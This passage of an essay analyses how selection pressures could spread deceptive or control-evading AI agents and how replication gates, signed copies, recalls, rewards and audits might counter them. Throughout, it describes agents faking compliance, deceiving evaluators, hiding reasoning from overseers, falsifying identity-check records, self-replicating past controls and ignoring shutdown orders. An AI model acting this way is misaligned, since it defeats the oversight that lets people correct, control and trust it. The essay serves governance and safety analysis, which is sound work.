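The assumption that fakers always succeed is more pessimistic. Suppose reviewers also flag a faker with probability q, so that its growth factor becomes m(1 − d)(1 − qπ). In Lo and Zhao's example, a q of 5%, half the rate at which reviewers wrongly flag honest agents, is enough for compliance to beat faking at every penalty. Escaping would not take over in that case, because at a cost of 0.20 it loses to compliance even at the maximum penalty. But if easier self-copying brought that cost below 0.19, a harsh enough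 penalty would favour escape.

Penalties also work only while they last. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, complying reduces an agent's copies by 5% each cycle, and nothing offsets this once the penalties end. After 50 cycles without penalties, the ratio of compliant to self-directed agents has fallen to about 8% of its starting value, since 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.077. If fakers have already taken over, the apparent compliance ends immediately, because they were serving themselves all along and stop looking compliant as soon as it no longer gets them copied.

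Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of these costs for real agents. The agents in their model also cannot anticipate a penalty and adjust their behaviour, as a capable agent might.

### When usefulness and deception both pay

Evasion can also spread without any penalty, if success depends partly on making a favourable impression. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (published in April 2026) examines this in a model where AI systems design their own successors. People cannot control which designs an AI proposes, but they decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive, which is that AI's fitness. Each AI can propose several successors, which propose their own, so the possible designs form an endlessly branching tree, whereas in biology a mutation can often reverse an earlier one.

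Almost anything can happen on such a tree, so a definite result requires two more assumptions. Fitness must have a ceiling, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which produces only exact copies of itself. Locked copies preserve any success a lineage has already achieved, even if its other descendants are worse. Under these assumptions, nearly all of the population eventually comes close to the highest fitness of any reachable design.

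The paper then supposes that fitness has two parts,

f = f_C + f_D,

where f_C comes from real capability and f_D from deceiving the people who evaluate the system. The two add together and evolve independently, so a deceptive system is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Suppose capability can contribute at most 8 units and deception at most 3. The highest total is 11, and a system can reach it only with the maximum of both. Since the population approaches the highest total, it has to approach both maxima.

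People might easily miss this outcome because the systems really would become more useful. An evaluator who checked only whether each generation did better work than the last would correctly find that it did, while deception also increased.

The result depends on deception having a net benefit. If evaluators detected it often enough that every deceptive strategy lost more than it gained, the best available f_D would be zero, and selection would favour capable systems that did not deceive. The result also depends on deception and capability being independent, but deception might use up time or ability that a system needs for its work. The model also leaves out how AI systems communicate with each other and react to human behaviour, so it cannot describe an arms race between deceivers and evaluators.

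The paper suggests that people could allocate computing power by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgement. This would remove the selection for deceiving human evaluators, though the paper accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the measure. The log-tampering agent exploited an automatic check in this way.

### Tests that favour deceptive beliefs

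A test can also favour harmful traits that are not strategies. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) represents each model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has two numbers: a signal, which is its effect on the model's score in an alignment test, and a value, which is its effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. A customer-service agent's habit of promising refunds it cannot deliver might be an example, if testers like how helpful it sounds.

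Each question in the test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is their average signal. A model becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

e^(βF),

where β is the strength of selection. In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies of their parents. The value of a belief has no direct effect on reproduction, so selection can act on it only through its correlation with the signal, called ρ. Before selection starts, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

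1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This is 25% when signal and value are unrelated, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when they match perfectly.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times. When signal and value were unrelated, deceptive beliefs made up 35% of the final total on average, about ten percentage points above their expected starting share. When the two matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Yet the average test score stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across all correlations, so an observer could not have told from the scores whether the surviving beliefs were mostly beneficial or did about as much harm as good.

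In a later version, beliefs came from three clusters: beneficial, neutral and deceptive. The deceptive cluster scored as well on average as the beneficial one. When the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of selection. The neutral cluster's average value was only slightly above zero, so it presumably also contained many beliefs with slightly negative value, which count as deceptive if their signal is positive.

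Mutation gave selection much more variation to act on. When offspring could swap some of their beliefs for new ones, the average score under strong selection rose from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not improve with the score. It was slightly negative under weak selection (−0.058) and a little lower under strong selection (−0.083).

Eicher also tried to improve the tests. An evaluator that gradually became better at telling signal from value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used on its own. Combining both measures with mutation worked best. It cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value, while scores stayed similar. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so some of them may contribute little to the combined result.

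This simulation shows that a test can increase deception without any model recognising the test or trying to pass it. However, the simulation contains no language models, and real traits seldom have a single fixed value. Real developers also find some of the deception and train against it, which most versions of the simulation leave out.

### The comparison with antibiotic resistance

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that efforts to control evolving AI will produce AI that evades control. In a passage of *Evolvable AI* that Boudry quotes, they compare control with antibiotics. An antibiotic that kills most but not all bacteria gives the survivors a large advantage, and their descendants inherit whatever protected them. Control that is less than 100% effective would likewise select for the ability to circumvent it.

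Boudry accepts this for agents that reproduce without human supervision. If such agents existed, every attempt to eradicate them would favour the ones hardest to eradicate. Boudry's objection concerns the models that companies breed now. Developers retrain deceptive models and select against deception in later releases, so deceptive models leave fewer descendants.

Whether deception costs copies depends on how often developers catch it. Suppose a deceptive variant leaves 1.1 copies for every copy an honest one leaves, unless developers catch it, in which case it leaves none. If they catch it with probability r each cycle, deception pays on average when

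(1 − r) · 1.1 > 1,

or when r is below about 9%. Developers would not need to catch most deceptive variants to make deception a losing strategy, which supports Boudry.

But some deceptive variants are easier to catch than others. Suppose 9% of variants initially deceive in obvious ways, which developers catch half the time, and 1% deceive in subtle ways, which developers catch 2% of the time. Suppose also that both kinds pass on their way of deceiving and that the developers' methods stay the same.

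| Cycle | Honest | Obviously deceptive | Subtly deceptive | Caught in that cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.02% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| 60 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.0% |

In the first cycle, deceptive variants leave on average only 0.6 copies for each copy an honest variant leaves, so Boudry is right about the average at that point. His claim still looks correct after ten cycles, when deception is rarer and developers hardly ever find any. But the subtle deceptive variants grow by 7.8% per cycle from the beginning and make up half the population by cycle 60, so Müller and colleagues are right about them.

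Subtle deception starts to decline once developers catch it more than about 9% of the time. They may not improve their methods before the subtle variants become common, but they have several advantages that doctors treating a resistant infection lack. They can change their tests in a day, withdraw a variant everywhere at once and go back to an older version.

Bacteria also have a larger supply of variation. *‘Evolution-Proofing’ Antibacterials* (Ross-Gillespie and Kümmerli, 2014) explains that resistant mutants arise regularly because bacteria live in large populations and readily swap genes, but denies that resistance is wholly inevitable. A company that compares a handful of candidate models per release gives evasion few chances to appear. A company is closer to the bacterial case if it lets agents rewrite their own prompts thousands of times a day and copies successful prompts between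 teams.

So Boudry's reply is strongest for deception that people notice independently of the tests that determine which variants get copied, as users did with GPT-4o's flattery. The antibiotic comparison fits better when developers use the same fixed test to detect deception and to choose which variants to copy, and nobody checks for deception independently, because the deceptive variants that remain are the ones the test cannot detect.

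Developers may also hesitate to act on what they find. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, point to a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. OpenAI faced a version of this trade-off when it accepted some flattery in GPT-4o to keep other skills. If correcting deception makes a model worse at profitable work, a developer may stop after removing the most obvious cases.

Retraining also differs from an antibiotic in that it changes the model itself, whereas a drug selects among bacteria that already differ. Retraining can remove the tendency to deceive, so that descendants do not inherit it and one of the conditions for selection disappears, but it can also create a variant that evades detection. Lo and Zhao cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which penalising models for bad reasoning that overseers could see led the models to hide it. Detected deception should fall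 in either case, so developers need other evidence to tell whether the model they are about to copy has stopped deceiving or become better at hiding it.

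## Interventions on copying and inheritance

A company can limit how far a variant spreads and what its successors inherit, even if it cannot tell whether the variant has stopped deceiving. Selection requires copying, variation and inheritance, so removing one of these can work even against variants whose faults nobody has found.

| Measure | What it removes | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
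| Replication gates | Uncontrolled copying | Developers, companies that run agents, providers of computing power | Delay and reviewers' time |
| Exact, signed copies | Unplanned variation | Developers and whoever runs the servers | Slower learning and repairs |
| Provenance records and vetted ancestors | Inheritance of unwanted traits | Developers and sites that host models | Record-keeping, and repeating earlier improvements |
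| Recall | A whole lineage | Whoever controls the servers | Lost service |

### Replication gates

A replication gate prevents people and agents from making or running a copy without approval from a person or institution. One obvious place for a gate is around the stored weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of complying with EU law, describes how to build one. Under the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. They also run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to take its own weights out.

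The code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave. If a server can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying out a terabyte of weights takes 100 days, which gives security staff plenty of time to notice. But at that rate, the 50 kilobytes of text that make an agent distinctive would leave in half a second. Securing the weights therefore does little to stop agents that run on some company's model and copy only their prompts and notes.

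For those agents, the check has to come when a copy starts running. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want a person to approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The customer-service company could do this by keeping its cloud account password away from its agents. An agent that needs a helper would send a request to a separate program, which would issue a single-use key once a person agreed.

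If each of the 9,000 agents asks for a helper once a day and a reviewer needs a minute per request, reviewing takes 150 hours a day, or the work of about 19 people. After a few hundred harmless requests, the reviewers would probably start approving requests without reading them.

*Evolutionary AI Control* points out that bodies have separate controls on how much a cell multiplies and on whether its traits can reach the next generation. Similarly, the company could let each agent start up to five helpers from an approved package without asking, as long as the helpers cannot start others and the company deletes their notes afterwards. Reviewers would then need to examine only the packages that will have successors.

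Companies that rent out servers could also require an identifiable person to take responsibility for each account. But an agent that uses its owner's account, or a stolen one, would pass this check. The check also wouldn't apply when an agent breaks into computers, as the agents tested by Air and colleagues did.

Even a small leak can matter if the approved population keeps growing. *Evolutionary AI Control* models this with

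Uₜ₊₁ = b·Uₜ + c·Hₜ,

where H is the number of authorised agents, U is the number of unauthorised ones, c is the rate at which authorised agents produce unauthorised copies, and b is the factor by which the unauthorised population would change on its own. Suppose the company starts with 9,000 authorised agents and adds 10% a month. Each month one agent in 1,000 produces an unauthorised copy, and defenders work fast enough that the unauthorised population would otherwise halve. Every escaped line eventually dies out, yet the company can expect 47 unauthorised copies after a year and 148 after two. If it stopped growing, the number would settle at 18. Each escape is also another chance for a heritable change that lets a line grow.

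Rules that are safe separately can also fail in combination. Suppose a company has two pools of servers. Under one rule, each agent in the first pool starts two agents in the second and shuts down, while agents in the second pool can start none. The population dies out after two generations. A second rule reverses the roles of the pools and has the same result. But if the company switches between the two rules every generation, the population can double each time. Gate designers therefore have to test the rules together and cover every way of making a successor, including passing on an agent's notes.

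### Exact and signed copies

A digital signature can keep approved copies identical. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the whole package of weights, instructions and code, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Before a server loads the package, it recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so the server rejects the altered package. This prevents accidental errors and an agent's edits to its own instructions from reaching its successors between releases.

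The check takes little computing, but it makes learning harder. An agent's memory changes with every conversation, so nobody can sign it in advance. The company has to delete the notes after each task or keep them from successors until somebody has reviewed them. Either way, it loses or delays useful discoveries along with tricks such as hiding the option of a cash refund. Urgent repairs also have to wait for a signature.

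A valid signature is evidence that nobody has altered a package since the developer signed it, but not that the package is safe. If the company signs G, the variant that falsifies its records, every copy will falsify records in the same way. Identical copies also share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on all 9,000. Signing also doesn't stop selection among existing variants. D, E and F could all have valid signatures, and F, which skips the most identity checks, would still spread. The measure works only on servers that check signatures, and anyone who runs their own server can turn off that check.

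### Provenance and vetted ancestors

In their abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, Müller and colleagues propose to "treat model variants as genetic material". This means recording the origins of merged models and adapters (the small add-on files from fine-tuning) and reviewing both before use. Rana and Singh would also keep records of prompts, memories, tools, deployment settings, and the reward models that score answers during training.

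Records help engineers trace inheritance, though they do not prevent it. If the company learns that F skips identity checks, it can look up every variant that engineers fine-tuned from F, merged with it or trained on its transcripts. Merging makes the search much larger, since a model with two parents in every generation can have 1,024 ancestors ten generations back. The search fails wherever somebody copied a prompt without recording it.

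Building each release from a vetted ancestor, instead of from the latest version, limits how far unwanted traits can accumulate. Suppose every round of fine-tuning accidentally raises the rate of skipped checks by half a percentage point. After ten releases, the rate is five points higher if each release builds on the one before, but only half a point higher if engineers start from the same ancestor every time. In experiments by Roe and colleagues, restarting from the original weights mostly stopped traits from growing.

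Engineers also have to track the source of the training examples. The preference for owls that Vo and colleagues tracked passed through fresh copies of the original model because each copy learned from its predecessor's output. Suppose the company restarts from the ancestor but trains on the previous version's transcripts, and the new version picks up 61% of the previous version's extra skipping from them. König and colleagues found that share for a different trait in one Qwen model. The increase would then level off at 0.5/(1 − 0.61), or about 1.3 points.

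When each release starts from a vetted ancestor, engineers must repeat every useful improvement made since that ancestor. OpenAI accepted some flattery in GPT-4o to avoid similar rework. The method also depends on how well people vetted the ancestor, because every later release inherits any fault they missed.

### Recall

A recall removes a variant and its descendants. Rana and Singh want agent variants to be revocable. A company could do this by requiring every running agent to renew its permission daily. If the company withdrew a variant, all copies would stop within a day, even on servers it had forgotten about, as long as those servers enforced the rule.

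A recall also has to include earlier versions with the same fault. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored a version of GPT-4o that also flattered users. Recalls miss models that other people have distilled from a variant, because those models contain none of its files. A recall that reaches 99.9% of 9,000 copies leaves nine, which is enough to restart the lineage if anyone, or the agents themselves, can copy them.

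Customers lose their service during a recall unless an older approved version is ready to take over. A developer that withdraws a popular model can also lose subscribers, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and the people who downloaded them can turn off signature checks and fine-tune the model without recording it. Under the EU code, a developer's duty to secure the weights ends when it makes them public. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. This is reasonable as a rule about theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but each more capable open release can reduce the number of models that signatories have to guard.

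The best time to act is therefore before a developer publishes a model's weights. One option in the code is staged access, in which a developer first lets vetted users reach the model through its own servers, then widens access if monitoring finds no serious problems. Signatories must also make their safeguards robust to attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. This standard is hard to meet for public weights, since Baines and colleagues made a model stop following its charter with only a few contrary examples.

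Some measures still help after a model is published. Sites that host models can remove dangerous variants and require people to record each variant's parents, which slows the spread of dangerous variants but does not delete existing copies. The customer-service company can build on a public model and still run only variants that it has reviewed and signed. Checks by compute providers remain useful for the largest models, which need data-centre hardware, but not for models small enough to run at home. Containing those smaller models depends largely on whether people secure their own devices against intruders.

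### How complete control has to be

Müller and colleagues' main demand, as summarised by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that people must keep "absolute and complete" centralised control of AI reproduction. They argue that imperfect control selects for agents that can escape it. Complete control is already impossible for models with public weights, and for future models it would require cooperation from every country where somebody could train or host one.

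Complete control may also be unnecessary. Selection for escape requires heritable differences in how well agents escape. If all the approved agents are exact copies, a leaky gate lets some of them out without favouring better escapers. The danger increases once they are out, because they may reach servers that do not check signatures, and their descendants can begin to vary. Gates and signatures together could therefore still work despite a small leak if defenders removed escaped agents faster than they multiplied. That is still difficult, but possible without controlling every computer.

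Boudry considers the danger much smaller than Müller and colleagues do, but writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that self-replicating agents in the wild "should likely be banned outright". This fits Boudry's criticism of the precautionary principle, because companies can copy useful agents themselves, so a ban on releasing self-replicating agents would sacrifice few benefits.

Boudry does not expect a ban to work perfectly. *What Does AI Want?* argues that it will be very hard to predict which escaped agents might cause trouble, let alone block every way they could arise. Boudry therefore also wants well-behaved AI systems to hunt down the ones that get through. This is a more realistic aim than complete control, but it requires defenders to keep hunting indefinitely.

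### Rana and Singh's assessment

Rana and Singh think regulators first need a way to decide which systems require such controls. In July 2026 they proposed an "evolvability risk assessment", which would cover whether a system can become a lineage as well as how capable its model is. To show why this is urgent, they cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run.

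An assessor would look for the five properties that a system needs to evolve. Developers of high-impact systems would also have to keep lineage records and meet thresholds before release. Suppose the customer-service company now lets its agents start helpers and rewrite their own prompts.

| Property | What the assessor finds | What Rana and Singh would require |
|---|---|---|
| Creating new instances | Agents start helpers whenever the queue is long | No deployment without supervision |
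| Persistence | New agents receive the best sellers' prompts and notes | Lineage records for both |
| Variation | Agents rewrite their own prompts | Signed variants that the company can revoke |
| Selection pressure | The company copies the agents with the highest monthly sales | No specific threshold |
| Outside access | Agents can browse the web, pay refunds and rent servers | No renting of servers by agents, a sandbox, and independent logs of risky actions |

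The deployment has all five properties and would fail the assessment. For it to pass, the company would have to approve helpers in advance, stop agents from renting servers, and refuse to run a rewritten prompt until someone had signed it. Independent logs would also help expose variant G. G can falsely record that it checked a customer's identity, but a log kept by separate software would show no check before the refund.

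Rana and Singh list selection pressures among the things to assess, but none of their thresholds changes what the company rewards. If the company keeps copying the agents with the highest monthly sales, engineers who write and sign the next prompts may reproduce the same bad habits more slowly.

Most of the thresholds are pass-or-fail rules, so regulators would still need to add some numbers. For example, Rana and Singh want tests of whether an agent accepts being shut down in situations unlike those it was trained on, but they do not specify how many tests. If an agent ignores a shutdown order once in 1,000 such situations, the company needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Regulators would also have to decide which systems count as high-impact.

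### Rules in force in late 2026

The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the EU's AI Act, includes models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that need attention. Recitals explain a law's purpose, while its articles impose the duties. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), those duties require providers of the most advanced models to address the risk that people lose control of those models.

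The code of practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication among the possible causes. Signatories must assess this risk for every model the code covers. They must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level it has not reached, and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce it, if necessary by withholding, restricting or recalling the model. If a model takes its own weights out of secure storage, the developer must report this within five days of learning that the model was involved.

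The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a new assessment if a model changes enough between releases to undermine the developer's earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable. The developer must complete the assessment before releasing the change.

These rules do not ban self-replication or require a person to approve each copy an agent makes. They apply only to model developers, so they would not bind the customer-service company if it only built agents on another developer's model. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 developers.

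The small models in Anthropic's warning about household devices would probably fall outside the code. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 9 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 8 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, based partly on its autonomy and the tools it can use.

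Developers' safety frameworks may not fill these gaps, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both relaxed their rules on replication. A developer that signs the EU code must have a framework that sets risk levels for loss of control and the safeguards required at each level. But the developer chooses the levels, and none has to concern replication specifically.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and have it taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*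 (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the work on the safety chapter had called for 100 in the office's AI safety unit.

The AI Office also depends on developers to report incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post.

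## Interventions on what earns more copies

Limits on copying do not change which agents a company wants to copy. As long as variant F sells well because it skips identity checks, engineers have a reason to approve more variants like it. Changing what earns copies can remove that reason. Ideally, the agents that serve people best would have the most successors.

### Restoring the agents that served people

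The agents in a lineage share weights, software and often servers, so one fault can stop them all at once, and somebody then has to repair and restart them. If people mainly restart the agents that have served them well, good service helps the lineage survive such faults, and selection can favour it even though it means fewer copies in normal times. Lo and Zhao modelled this idea mathematically.

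Each agent in the model either provides a service to people, which counts as aligned behaviour, or puts all its resources into getting copied, which counts as self-directed. A lineage passes on the share of its agents that show aligned behaviour. One cycle of training and deployment takes three months to a year.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Shock probability: the chance that a shared failure hits the lineage in a given cycle |
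| c | Cost of aligned behaviour, as a fraction of the copies an agent would otherwise leave |
| s | Targeting accuracy: the chance that people reward or restore an aligned agent (for a self-directed agent, the chance is 1 − s) |
| B | Reward in a normal cycle, as a fraction of the copies a self-directed agent would leave without it |
| H | Copies that people restore, after a failure, for each agent they choose to help |
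| A | Copies per agent that the lineage can restore by itself |

If a self-directed agent leaves m copies in a normal cycle without rewards, then with rewards an aligned agent leaves m(1 − c + sB) on average and a self-directed one leaves m(1 + (1 − s)B). The aligned agent does at least as well when

(2s − 1) · B ≥ c.

Aligned agents also do better after a failure if s is above 50%, so selection then favours full alignment. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 0.10, the reward must be at least 0.10/0.8, or 0.125, which means people add at least one copy for every eight that a self-directed agent normally leaves. The minimum reward rises to 0.20 at 75% accuracy and 0.50 at 60%. At 50%, no reward is large enough, because people reward both kinds of agent equally often.

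### What restoration can sustain without rewards

If people only restore agents after failures and give no rewards in between, the aligned share that grows fastest in the long run is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. Here p/c measures the value of the insurance. The part with 1 − s subtracts the help that self-directed agents get by mistake, and the part with A/H subtracts the lineage's ability to restore itself.

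Suppose each cycle has a 2% chance of a failure, aligned agents earn 10% fewer copies in a normal cycle, people never misjudge an agent, and the lineage cannot restore itself. The best aligned share is then 0.02/0.10, or 20%. A lineage with no aligned agents dies out at the first failure, while a fully aligned lineage survives but earns 10% fewer copies in every normal cycle. Over 50 cycles with one failure, a lineage with a 20% aligned share ends up 13 times as large as a fully aligned lineage that started at the same size, even though people restore only a fifth of its agents after the failure.

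Mistakes quickly reduce the share, to about 15% at 95% accuracy and 8% at 90%. Below about 86% accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all. Self-restoration has a similar effect. Even with perfect targeting, alignment vanishes once the lineage can restore about one copy for every five that people restore. Agents could therefore lose the incentive to serve people while people still did most of the restoring.

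A lineage that invests in its own repair systems can reach the point where a given amount of resources restores more copies through self-repair than through service to people. In the model, the lineage then abruptly drops the service entirely. Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If A/H is 0.03 and the number of agents grows tenfold while the repair staff stays the same size, A/H rises to 0.30 and alignment vanishes. Replication gates would help by stopping agents from restarting themselves without approval.

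Selection may also favour some alignment, but not enough. Lo and Zhao compared how much alignment selection favours with how much is needed to keep the human population from shrinking as AI becomes abundant. They drew 400,000 combinations of illustrative values for agents that could not restore themselves. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of them without rewards and in 36.4% with a reward of 0.20. These percentages are not real-world probabilities, since nobody knows the right ranges for the values. But they suggest that people should reward good service all the time rather than count on disasters to make it worthwhile.

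### Why people may stop checking

Rewards and restoration both depend on people checking which agents served them well. Suppose 100 companies use the same agents, and one spends $1,000 a month on these checks. The agents improve, and every company gains $50 a month. The checks produce $5,000 of benefit, but the company that pays for them loses $950. Economists call such checks a public good, because companies benefit whether or not they contribute.

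Lo and Zhao model two types of people, those who target their help and those who help agents at random. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who target always do worse than those who help at random, and they eventually disappear. With the 2% failure rate and the cost of 0.10, selection favours some alignment only if more than 71% of people target perfectly. If their targeting is 95% accurate, the threshold is 79%.

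Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep part of the benefit, but only once enough people take part. When few people target, agents have no reason to serve anyone, so there is no benefit to keep. In the model these changes take human generations because people inherit their type, but companies could stop checking within a month.

One remedy is to pay somebody to check on everyone's behalf. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, modelled journalists and other commentators who advise users on which AI products are safe. If users follow the advice, investigating pays for a commentator when

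cost of investigating < q · (b + w),

where q is the chance of being wrong without investigating, b is the reputation gained from correct advice and w is the reputation lost through wrong advice. If q is 20% and b and w together are worth $50,000, nobody will spend more than $10,000 on an investigation, however much harm it would prevent. If users ignore the advice, investigating never pays. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that good governance has to manage the costs and incentives of people who provide such information, which in practice probably means subsidising them.

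### What happens after control ends

Penalties and gates can establish aligned behaviour but do not make it last after they are removed. In the earlier example, where aligned behaviour reduced an agent's copies by 5% per cycle and nothing rewarded it, the ratio of aligned to unaligned agents fell to about 8% of its starting value in 50 cycles. At that rate, a population that was 90% aligned when control ended would be about 41% aligned after 50 cycles and about 5% aligned after 100.

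The decline is slower if people keep preferentially restoring aligned agents. In three simulated cases, Lo and Zhao removed a penalty and a reward but kept accurate restoration. The aligned share averaged at least 87% over the next 50 cycles, though selection would eventually reduce it to 20–48%. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to approach those levels. A regulator who checked the agents a few years after lifting controls would see little change and might wrongly conclude that the controls were no longer necessary.

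Real agents could change much sooner, because learning and deliberate search can produce adaptation faster than selection alone, as Lo and Zhao show in their companion paper. It is safest to establish targeted rewards before relaxing control. If the rewards come later, aligned variants have to recover from whatever small share remains, and if none remain, selection cannot bring them back.

### Assumptions that could overturn these results

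The 20% share requires agents of one lineage to act independently, so that some serve people while others do not. Copies with identical weights may all make the same choice. If they do, the lineage cannot mix the two behaviours, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With the same failure rate and cost, and no rewards, selection would favour full alignment only if targeting accuracy were above 99.4% or, with perfect targeting, if self-restoration were below 0.6% of human restoration.

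People may also restore agents for the wrong reasons. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in response to users who missed its warmth, and some of what they missed was flattery. A developer that restarts its most profitable agents first is targeting service to people only if profit tracks it. This seems to be the most serious practical weakness of the model, since low accuracy is enough to eliminate alignment.

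Nobody has a record of failures from which to estimate p. Many real failures leave the stored weights intact, so the developer can restart every agent at once without choosing among them. Lo and Zhao leave out agents that foresee how people will respond or influence the institutions that judge them. Such agents might serve people well only while somebody is deciding which agents to restore.

### Agents selected for tasks and conduct

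An employer wants an agent to finish its tasks and follow rules of conduct, but these aims can conflict. For example, a customer who wants an immediate refund would prefer the agent to skip the identity check. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) examines such conflicts. It is the source of the earlier example in which finishing the task is rewarded 80% of the time and good conduct the rest.

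An agent that always puts the task first earns a reward 80% of the time, while one that follows the 80-to-20 mixture earns one only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A company that tested agents one by one would therefore choose the first agent, even though that agent's lineage cannot last. The company would make the same mistake if it used a test environment that scored only finished tasks.

Giving the agent fixed weights for the two aims does not solve the problem, because if it gives any weight to the value of a task, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. In one example, situations ranged in value from 0.25 to 3. With the best possible weights, the agent broke a strict rule more than half the time once the task's value exceeded 3.4.

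An agent could instead learn from experience how often people reward each choice in each situation. Its chance of putting the task first is then

(a + k) / (a + b + n),

where n is the number of times the situation has come up, k is the number of times people rewarded the task, and a and b represent its initial leaning. This chance approaches the true frequency as experience accumulates. But if the agent later trains in an environment that rewards only finished tasks, it gradually loses what it learned.

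| Times people rewarded good conduct | Task-only examples that reverse the habit | Task-only examples before a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The table assumes that a and b are both 1 and that somebody checks one agent after each example. If they check 100 agents instead, the 37 in the last row falls to about 4. More training in good conduct therefore protects the general habit much better than it prevents the first violation. If the agent also forgets, so that each new example replaces a tenth of what it knew, seven task-only examples reverse the habit, however long the earlier training lasted.

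Small neural networks behaved similarly. One network that kept training on its whole history broke the strict rules 12% of the time after 21 task-only examples per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke them more than 97% of the time after 3.5. Nobody has run this experiment on language models, but Baines and colleagues easily overrode their model's trading charter, which suggests that real models may not weigh old and new evidence as evenly as the formula does.

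Some rules should be absolute. In a situation where people never want the task to come first, an agent with no initial leaning would break the rule 4.5 times on average over 139 occasions. A prohibition avoids this but is dangerous if the designer is wrong about what people want. If people want the task to come first on 5% of occasions, and on those occasions copy only agents that put it first, a lineage with the prohibition lasts 20 occasions on average. The customer-service company can safely prohibit agents from falsifying records. It has less reason to be certain about refunds for customers who have lost their receipts, so its agents should learn from people's judgements when to give them.

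In the model, an agent whose choice goes unrewarded leaves no copies, which is harsher than most real selection. Its agents cannot ask for clarification, which would often be the best choice, or manipulate the people who judge them. Agents learn whatever their environment rewards, which may include skipping checks.

### Evaluation independent of the developer

In all these models, someone has to judge agents' behaviour accurately. A developer has access to the best evidence but profits from a favourable verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the most capable systems and the companies behind them, with secure access to confidential information.

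They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They recommend the second, which requires more access and covers the whole company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An auditor in 2026 could therefore probably detect that variant F skips checks, but might miss a fault that the company was determined to hide.

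Auditors are also subject to selection. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, lenient firms will win clients, and strict firms will lose them or become more lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and developers. They also call for new ways of paying auditors. For example, all developers could pay into a fund that assigns auditors at random, so that leniency would no longer bring in clients.

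An audit goes out of date when the agent changes, so an annual audit is soon obsolete if the company rewrites the agent's prompts daily. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend automatic monitoring between full audits and want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. Even an accurate audit affects selection only if somebody uses it to decide which variants to buy, copy or withdraw.

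### Objective measures with a ceiling

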